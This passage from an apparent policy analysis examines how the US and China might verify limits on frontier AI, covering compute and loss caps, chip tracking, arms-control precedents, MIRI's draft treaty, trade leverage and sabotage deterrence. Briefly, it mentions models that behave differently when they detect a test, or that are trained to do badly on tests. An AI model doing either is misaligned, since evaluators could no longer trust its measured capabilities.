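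In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) writes that this looks like "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN is right about fixed caps, but chip counts would still be useful because a state also needs chips to run a model. A hidden site with 900 chips might train a dangerous model, but it couldn't run the huge number of copies that would make the model most valuable to a government.

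Negotiators could set the cap much lower and keep lowering it. Of the agreements Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four have numerical limits and would ban training above levels between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The strictest limit, 10²⁴, is in MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also restricts some research. A run of that size needs only about 320 chips for 90 days, so MIRI would move AI chips into monitored sites and watch even small clusters. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a cap at this level would cover many companies that are far from the frontier.

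Another idea is to cap the results of training instead of the computing used. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Better algorithms reduce the loss just as more chips do, so they would not make such a cap outdated, as they would a cap on computing. But the cap would not cover what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

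Companies could also game a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad loss but could still be extremely capable. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, and think an outside body could fairly easily make a shared test for all the leading companies. Negotiators would have to hurry, because OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

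Under any cap on training that leaves research alone, researchers can keep finding better methods that nobody may use at full scale. A state that breaks the agreement can then use them all at once, a further weakness that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for two years, 32,000 chips could match the original 90-day run in two and a half days, long before inspectors who needed a month to investigate an alarm could finish.

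### Research, copying and open models

To avoid an overhang, the two states would also have to limit research on algorithms, which is much harder to check than training. A few people with a modest number of chips can find a better method, and their work does not stand out in satellite images or power bills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a lasting halt would have to cover computing, algorithms and data together. If Patel and Han's results hold at larger scales, a ban on new training methods alone would miss most of the gain, because preparing better data looks like ordinary work.

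Inspectors would have to rely mainly on evidence from large experiments, interviews and informants. Informants will become scarcer if AI systems take over the research, since fewer people will know what a company is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's research AI performs, and Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor that figure. Governments could at least use it to see when informants were becoming a weaker check.

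Distillation also needs relatively little computing, because the stronger model's developer has already done most of the training work. An inspector would see what looks like ordinary training on text. Re-running a declared sample would reproduce the result but would not prove where the text came from. The stronger model's owner has the best chance of detecting distillation, by spotting large numbers of similar requests, but a careful copier can spread those over many accounts. Requiring companies to report such customers to an inspectorate would expose other people's data.

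Inspectors can easily police an open-weight model until it is published, but they cannot track the copies afterward. A hidden project can start from a published model and add a small amount of training, so its own chips do only a fraction of the total computation. It would also start close behind closed models, since open-weight models trail them by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI.

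### Which limits are easiest to check

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that verifying a halt requires knowing where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. Inspectors can learn a good deal today about where the chips are, but much less about how they are used or what the models can do.

| What the limit covers | Main evidence | Easiest way to cheat | How well it can be checked today |
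|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales, buildings | Keep older chips off the books | Fairly well for tens of thousands of chips, poorly for hundreds |
| Training | Records from chips, repeated samples | Train at a small hidden site | Poorly against a determined state |
| Capabilities | Tests of the model | Hold back the best model, or train it to do badly on tests | Fairly well for public models, poorly for secret ones |
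| Deployment | Public products and published weights | Use the model privately | Well for public release, very poorly for internal and military use |

Limits on chips are the easiest to check but the crudest, since better algorithms keep making the same chips more useful. Limits on capabilities target the danger directly, but inspectors can only test the models they know about, and some models already behave differently when they detect a test. Rules on public releases are easy to check because anyone can see which products and weights a company has released. But most of the incidents of summer 2026 took place during tests, which such rules would not have covered.

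Limits on military uses are even harder to verify. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful than most about AI agreements in general and describe workable ways to verify them, but they warn of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A drone's software can be changed in minutes, and armies don't want their rivals to read the code.

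The world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace frontier AI, as AI company employees wrote in a July letter quoted by Fortune (2026). More research would help develop them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends preparing verification measures through the official AI dialogue with China. An agreement signed in early 2027 would come too soon to use those tools, so it would have to rely on declarations, chip counts, satellites and informants. These could help check compliance with a ban on very large new data centres or on publishing the weights of certain models, but they could not show that a company had stopped training better models in the data centres it already has.

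## What assurances Washington and Beijing would each require

Neither government has said what assurances it would need before limiting frontier AI, but their complaints about each other and outside analysts' proposals give a fairly good idea. Washington would mostly want to know what computing power China is hiding. Beijing would want to know what American companies can do with unreleased models, and what foreign inspectors would do with the information they collect. Some of these demands are easy to meet, but others conflict because the information that would reassure one government is often a military or commercial secret of the other.

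### Washington's list

American negotiators would want proof that China has no hidden data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a verified pause in which each state declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and developers train models only in audited clusters. No American official has publicly demanded such proof, since none has proposed a pause, but a president would be very unlikely to sign one without it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts attribute 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China but cannot name the company that owns them. Another 3.36 million belong to a mix of small and unknown owners elsewhere, so Beijing could raise a similar concern with Washington.

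Washington would also want to know what computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Of the assurances listed, this comes closest to an official demand, because the Commerce Department's November rule already requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. Beijing could not give this assurance alone, because a data centre in Malaysia, for example, is subject to Malaysian law. Its operator would have to report to the inspectors too.

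Judging by recent American accusations, Washington would probably ask for evidence that China has no state project hidden behind the companies it declares. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese labs of systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Officials who believe that Beijing helps its companies copy American models will not be satisfied with a declaration from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

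The same accusation suggests that the Americans would want protection against theft. During a pause, American companies would still hold their best models and the research for the next ones, and a thief could steal years of work in a few files. Beijing could promise not to steal, as it did in September 2015, when Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Intrusions fell for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The two governments do not even agree that distillation is wrong, since China's commerce ministry calls it standard industry behaviour. Washington would therefore have to rely mainly on better security at its own companies.

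### Beijing's list

Chinese officials have good reason to want to see the models that American companies keep to themselves. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as a risk to Chinese infrastructure. An earlier article, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), described private Chinese worry about a powerful closed model that China cannot access. No Chinese official has publicly asked to inspect such models, so this demand is also an inference. But a pause that stopped new releases while American companies kept improving models in private would give Beijing very little. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that rival states begin by exchanging the locations of their major data centres and updates on what their internal models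 can do, partly so that each can judge whether the other is close to something catastrophic.

Beijing would also want proof that the American government can bind those companies. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in the autumn is voluntary, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows that Washington can stop a release, but a pause has to stop training. The Americans have a similar worry about China. According to ChinaTechNews, Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier official dialogue, said that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach" does not suit a subject as new as AI. Several Chinese agencies oversee the technology, so it is hard to know which of them could ensure that a promise is kept. It would help if the party created a "leading group" on AI, the kind of body that Xi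 often chairs, as Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks it might.

Inspections also raise the fear that inspectors will spy or pick targets for attack. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommended talks because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. American officials allege that China sends spies to track-two dialogues. Beijing has a stronger argument than either of these in the UN weapons inspections in Iraq. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed several of those services' sites. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter each other from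 racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage data centres, if necessary by physical attack. A list of data centres drawn up for inspectors would help a state plan such sabotage.

China's best-documented demand is that the United States ease export controls on chips. It has often made this a condition for talking about AI, according to ChinaTechNews, though an adviser to the government says it may no longer feel the need after the impressive models Chinese labs have released since April. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) recounts a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Beijing accepted the incident channel without any concession on chips, but a pause is different because American companies have about seven times as much computing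 power and would restart with that advantage when it ended.

### How a location check became a "backdoor"

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said it did so because American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and location features, and because American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It demanded that Nvidia explain the "backdoor security risks". Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator has published no evidence that they do.

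China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the summons does not prove that its officials were afraid. But the fear was reasonable. Earlier that year, Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, planned a bill to track chips after their sale and stop them from starting up if their owners lacked the right licence. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. A Chinese official reading this would see a single American plan to find China's chips and turn them off.

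The bill that Congress took up, the Chip Security Act, is milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft avoids any suggestion of mandatory kill switches, forbids features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves the more invasive mechanisms to a later study. The August 2025 text (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. A March 2026 version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including audits at the buyer's site and signals from the chip (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Congress may add the act to the annual defence bill, whose final text is due this month.

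Americans have objected to the tracking rules as well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the required features would give attackers a new way into the chips. In March 2026 Nvidia's trade association called the rules "potentially infeasible", though Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* warns that foreign buyers may avoid tracked chips. Inspectors would then have more untracked chips to look for.

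A location check can be much less revealing than Beijing fears. In the signal-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Beijing, but it is too imprecise for targeting a missile and of little use to inspectors who need to know which building holds 30,000 chips.

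China probably cares most about who controls the devices that track chips. The export rules let the United States track China's chips, while an agreement could put the same devices in both countries. Washington would then have to accept Chinese-approved equipment in American data centres, after spending years removing Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks because it might contain backdoors.

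### What earlier treaties let inspectors see

For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to admit American inspectors. The first nuclear weapons agreements, in the early 1970s, therefore relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two states destroyed 2,692 of them. Each could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, the Americans used an X-ray machine to check that a crate held a permitted missile and not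 a banned one that looked much like it. The machine showed enough of the missile to tell the two apart without revealing the rest of its design.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each state to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after they had landed. They could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them first, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not their shape. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he complained that the Americans wanted to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine had just attacked, with what he said was Western help. Beijing might raise the same objection, that inspections could help an enemy pick targets.

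Data centres would be harder to cover with so few visits. If China declared 100 sites and inspectors chose 18 at random each year, a given site would have an 18% chance of a visit that year. An operator could also switch the chips to a different task in seconds, whereas hiding a missile takes hours.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, including military bases. The host has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can block the inspection. MIRI modelled the inspections in its draft superintelligence treaty on this system. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the United States has accused several of cheating. A government that demanded one would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and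 it might expose a spy by showing that it knew exactly where to look.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it inside a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. Other countries learned the programme's size mainly from defectors. This is the obvious precedent for Washington's worry that China could hide a state AI project behind its declared companies. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, saying it would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and business secrets. American AI companies would probably raise the same objections to inspections of their models.

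### China and inspectors

China has accepted inspectors where the rules treat every member alike. It has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force the International Atomic Energy Agency's stronger inspection agreement, although nuclear powers can choose which civilian sites to offer. In the 1990s talks on a nuclear test ban, China wanted to require a two-thirds vote before inspectors could enter a country to look for a secret test. Negotiators settled on 30 votes on the treaty's 51-member council.

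Inspections that target China alone have gone badly. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where Saudi and American experts found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologise. Chinese officials still cite the case as a humiliation, and could cite it again if Washington accused China of hiding a data centre. In 2021 China also rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, which included auditing laboratories in Wuhan.

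The United States has not been much more open to inspection. Its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

China has declined to negotiate nuclear limits with the United States and Russia. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) attributes this to the gap in arsenals. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. In July 2020 a senior Chinese arms control official said Beijing would gladly join talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. New START expired in February, and Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Shenzhen declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*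 (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but it contains no arsenal limits, stockpile declarations or inspections. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

The United States has roughly eight times as many warheads as China and a similar lead in AI computing power. In both cases China can argue that openness hurts the weaker state more. A small missile force survives an attack partly because the attacker does not know where everything is, and a declared total would also show exactly how far behind China was. The comparison does not hold for the models themselves, where China is only about half a year behind and has little weakness to hide, though it still has secrets to protect. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*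 (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export limits on the best models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

### Showing compliance without showing the model

Inspectors could learn a good deal without seeing a model's weights. The least intrusive check is confirming that chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback when monitoring leaves doubt. The operator cuts the power, and inspectors continuously confirm that it stays off, without learning anything about anyone's research. The shutdown hurts customers, because the same chips run the models that people already use.

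For chips that stay on, inspectors could check the monitoring equipment without examining the data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitors. Baker and colleagues describe options that include off-chip monitoring devices vetted by both parties.

Suppose China builds 20 identical sensors for use in its own data centres. The Americans pick 10 at random to take apart and install the other 10. If China has rigged five of the 20, the chance that the Americans dismantle none of those five is only 1.6%. But random choice cannot reveal a weakness in the design common to all 20, so engineers from both countries would have to understand the sensor completely.

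Baker and colleagues also warn about verification tools that can be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. A simpler answer to the Nvidia dispute is to leave out the shutdown function, since a sensor that can only report can do no worse than leak information. Each state could also run its own checks, as MIRI proposes, so that neither has to accept an international body's verdict. MIRI's draft borrows a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that neither state will interfere with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring. Both states would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this, since large data centres are already visible from space.

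### What neither government has a way to accept

Military and intelligence computing is the largest gap. An agreement that exempts it would let each state move a forbidden project to an army base, while one that covers it would let inspectors into some of the most secret buildings in each country. Switching the chips off would protect their contents but also stop the military work, and neither government has suggested that it would agree to that.

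A company also cannot prove that it has no better model than the one it shows. Inspectors could test a declared model on the company's own computers and receive only a pass or fail result, but the test would not detect a model the company had not declared. Logs of everything the company's chips had done would help, but they would contain the research the company most wants to protect.

Time may be the hardest constraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that mutual restraint holds only while each state still has time to respond if the other secretly advances. That depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that breaks the agreement needs to reach the prohibited capability. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host state gets at least 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection and can then keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours, a total of five days. A state that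 had saved up two years of improvements in training methods might need only two and a half days for a forbidden run, so inspectors on that timetable would arrive after the model was complete.

### The least that each limit would need

The combinations below are inferences from the demands and precedents above.

| Limit | Least that Washington would need | Least that Beijing would need | Could they provide it now? |
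|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | A named Chinese office with authority to answer | American companies obliged to report incidents promptly | Yes |
| Exchange of test methods | Chinese experts with authority to discuss more than a script | Tests that do not require access to Chinese models | Yes, for methods that reveal no attack techniques |
| Limits on use | A clear list of forbidden uses, and evidence about who was behind an attack | The same | For nuclear decisions, as a pledge without checks; poorly for cyberattacks |
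| Forbidden capabilities | Tests of Chinese models before anyone publishes the weights | Tests of American models in internal use | Only for models that companies declare |
| Pacing | Declared sites, chip counts and the names of those renting chips abroad | A binding American rule on training, regular reports on internal models, and terms that do not freeze the chip gap | In part, after a change in American law |
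| Pause | All of the above, with most large clusters off or monitored, and some answer on military sites | The same, with an end date and inspectors who cannot shut chips down | No |

Each government might accept weaker proof of compliance for a short pause than for one lasting several years, because the other side would gain little by cheating. Given an American lead of about six months, China would still be behind if it cheated throughout a three-month pause and made three months of progress. If the United States cheated, its lead would grow to about nine months, which Beijing would resent but could survive. This holds only while three months of work is too little to produce a system that gives a decisive advantage, and AI that automates its own development would shorten the time needed.

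## Legal form, inducements and penalties

Even a three-month pause would need a written text, whose legal form would affect who has to approve it, how easily a later president can drop it and whether companies have to obey it. But legal form has a limited effect on whether an agreement lasts. American presidents have left ratified treaties, while Washington and Moscow kept to the main limits of SALT II, which was never ratified, for about seven years. A limit on AI would last only while each state expected to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Threats to restrict trade, offers of chips and threats of sabotage could all create that expectation, but none of them has a good record.

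### Four kinds of promise

| Form | Who approves it in Washington | Who approves it in Beijing | How a later government drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | The president | The leadership | By ignoring them |
| Non-binding arrangement | The president | The leadership | By announcing that it is leaving |
| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes with majorities in both houses | The State Council, or the legislature if the agreement is important | Usually by giving notice |
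| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the Senate | The legislature's Standing Committee | By giving notice, in practice without asking the Senate |

The two governments' agreements on AI since 2024 consist of parallel statements. A non-binding arrangement can be far more detailed. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal ran to more than 150 pages, with limits on centrifuges and rules for inspectors, yet the Obama administration told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

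A president can make some executive agreements alone, but perhaps not one restraining frontier AI. A 1961 law bars the government from committing to limit American "armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Opponents would surely argue that a model able to break into a power grid is an armament.

A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if every senator takes part. In 1999 only 48 senators voted for the nuclear test ban, which both the United States and China have signed but not ratified. Even a ratified treaty offers limited protection, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty this way in 2019.

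The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress is very unlikely to refuse a treaty that Xi wants, so Washington could infer little from its approval about what a later leader might do. In 2017 the Chinese foreign ministry said that the 1984 Joint Declaration, China's treaty with Britain on Hong Kong, no longer had any practical significance.

An act of Congress would probably reassure Beijing more than a treaty, because a president cannot repeal a law alone. Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 senators, which is hard but easier than finding the 67 needed for a treaty. For anything stronger than incident warnings, the best legal form for the United States is therefore probably an executive agreement that both houses approve, together with a law that sets the limit.

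### Binding the companies

Parallel statements and non-binding arrangements create no duties for private companies. Even a treaty might not, since the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. MIRI cites, as an example of such a law, Congress's amendments to the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

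Without a new law, officials would fall back on export controls. Cremean (2025), writing in a Berkeley law journal, says courts usually uphold the government's decisions under these rules. But the rules cover what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so they would not cover a training run in Texas for American customers. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026) describes the summer's action against Anthropic as brief curbs on foreign access to its models.

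Officials could stretch the rules by using the "deemed export" doctrine, under which a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the licence requirement could slow them considerably. A judge might still see this use of the doctrine as a training cap that Congress never passed.

Beijing could bind its companies faster than Washington could, since Chinese regulators can summon companies and give them orders. But Washington would find those orders harder to check than Beijing would find American law. A Chinese diplomat can read an American statute and follow the lawsuits about it, whereas an instruction to Alibaba might never become public.

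### A complete draft

MIRI's November 2025 draft is the most detailed proposal for a joint halt. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warns that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". The November draft is called an agreement and would work under more than one of the legal forms above.

The draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations applies to new training runs. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. A run above 10²² operations would need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, and could use only methods from an approved list. The draft also restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

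Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. The cluster limit supports the training limit because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

If one state suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Inspectors could then demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Penalties for a confirmed violation would range from extra monitoring to sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, a member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on the site. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first hand over or disable its large clusters.

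This procedure would probably fail in a dispute between the United States and China. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which approves inspections and rules on violations by consensus. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it was in breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. MIRI could fix this by giving each state a fixed number of inspections that need no vote, as the nuclear missile treaties did.

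The draft requires "credible evidence" for protective actions, but no advance vote. It also has the target promise not to retaliate if the attack was measured. It is hard to imagine either government signing that promise, or keeping it after a missile hit one of its data centres.

Another objection to the research restrictions is that someone would have to decide which papers bring superintelligence closer, even though work on controlling AI often needs the same methods and strong models as work on improving it. American courts might also reject the restrictions on free-speech grounds. MIRI cites the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research as a precedent, but notes that the Supreme Court has never settled whether they are constitutional.

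MIRI accepts several of the drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead and a halt that might last decades. It thinks a shorter pause might leave too little time to learn how to control superintelligence. A reader who puts the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence at 1% will probably find the draft absurd, while one who puts it at 30% may consider the drawbacks small by comparison.

MIRI does not expect governments to start with the full text. They could begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The early steps could take the form of parallel statements.

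### Threatening to restrict trade

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose threatening Chinese trade to promote cooperation, on the premise that China will not settle for permanent second place. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already argued against racing in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*.

For the threat to work, four more things have to be true:

1. Losing the trade would hurt China more than accepting the limit.
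2. The United States could bear its own losses for long enough.
3. Beijing would believe both that Washington would act and that it would stop once China complied.
4. Beijing would give in and not hit back with something worse.

The 2025 trade war is the obvious test of inducements and penalties, and it went badly for both. In April, Trump imposed triple-digit tariffs and banned sales of the H20 chip to China. China restricted exports of minerals and magnets that American factories depend on. Three months later Trump let the H20 sales resume, which The Japan Times (2025) called a dramatic reversal.

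Much the same thing happened in the autumn. Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, which he never imposed. At the end of October the two governments suspended the subsidiaries rule and the new rare earth controls together, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

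Washington is probably held back less by the total cost of lost trade than by its dependence on a few small parts. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a sharp decoupling would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. That is about $100 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of American output, and a government that feared extinction would pay it. But a car factory without magnets stops within weeks, and the Asia Society expects that replacing even some of China's mineral supply will take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

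Goldstein and Salib can fairly reply that the 2025 tariffs are a poor test of their proposal. Trump wanted many things at once, including less fentanyl, a smaller trade deficit and a deal on TikTok, and he kept changing the terms. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* includes a warning from autumn 2025 that his repeated 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage. A threat that allies joined and that made one clear demand might work better.

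Beijing would find a demand for AI restraint harder to accept than a demand to buy soybeans. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the emergency law behind most of the 2025 tariffs does not authorise tariffs, so the president would have to use slower or narrower powers, or restrict exports instead. For now, China has good reason to expect that it can outlast an American trade threat, and it could be fairly sure of this if Washington set a deadline for an AI deal and then extended it twice.

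### Offering chips

An agreement that eased the chip controls would look less to Beijing like accepting permanent second place. But Washington has already loosened the controls without asking for any restraint, and China promised nothing about AI in return. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of chips such as the H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue, which goes to the American government, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

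An earlier deal gave the US government 15% of the revenue from weaker chips sold to China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) criticised the deal for mixing national security with trade. The deal also weakened Washington's bargaining position, because China has no reason to limit its AI in exchange for something it can simply buy.

China's demand for the chips is unclear. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported orders for more than two million H200s, which would have roughly doubled the country's computing power. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few. FDD reports that Beijing planned to limit purchases and deny subsidies for some of the approved chips, which may explain the difference. Chinese companies seem to want the chips much more than their government does.

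Supplying chips also makes cheating easier. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, warned that the H200 decision was "possibly decisive in the AI race" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Suppose Washington delivered two million H200s in eight quarterly batches, each after a clean inspection, and China broke the agreement after a year. China would keep a million chips, enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

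Renting China computing power in monitored data centres would avoid this, because the owner can end the rental, but Beijing would dislike it for the same reason. Sharing research is another possible inducement. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two governments explore sharing AI research. This could work for safety methods but would be risky for anything that makes a model more capable.

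The closest precedent, a 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea, is discouraging. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for two civilian reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted eight years, but the reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. Each government said the other had broken the deal. If a deal with China offered chips, early signs of the same trouble would include late deliveries and Congress blocking export licences the president had promised.

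Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere between the two. That would be a poor basis for an AI deal, because Chinese companies would get enough chips that the offer of additional ones would be less tempting, and enforcement would be too weak to serve as a threat.

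### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence that requires no agreement. They expect a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence to sabotage the project, because the rival would either gain control over everyone or lose control of its AI. Knowing this, neither state would try to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

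Deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because it relies on fear, so it requires neither trust between the two states nor approval by the US Senate. But it works only if a state can recognise a dangerous AI project in time and stop it without starting a war.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies an assumption behind the strategy of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which is that outsiders can observe and interrupt some level of progress early enough to prevent superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the strategy allows, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical. Hidden improvements in algorithms could leave very little time to act.

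False alarms are just as serious. Suppose spies watch 100 large data centres, one of which hides a forbidden project. They have a 90% chance of flagging that one and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. On average they would flag about five innocent sites, so a flagged site would have only about a 15% chance of being the right one, which is too low for most presidents to bomb China.

Covert sabotage is less dangerous than bombing, but it may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. AI that finds and fixes security flaws could make projects this secure fairly soon.

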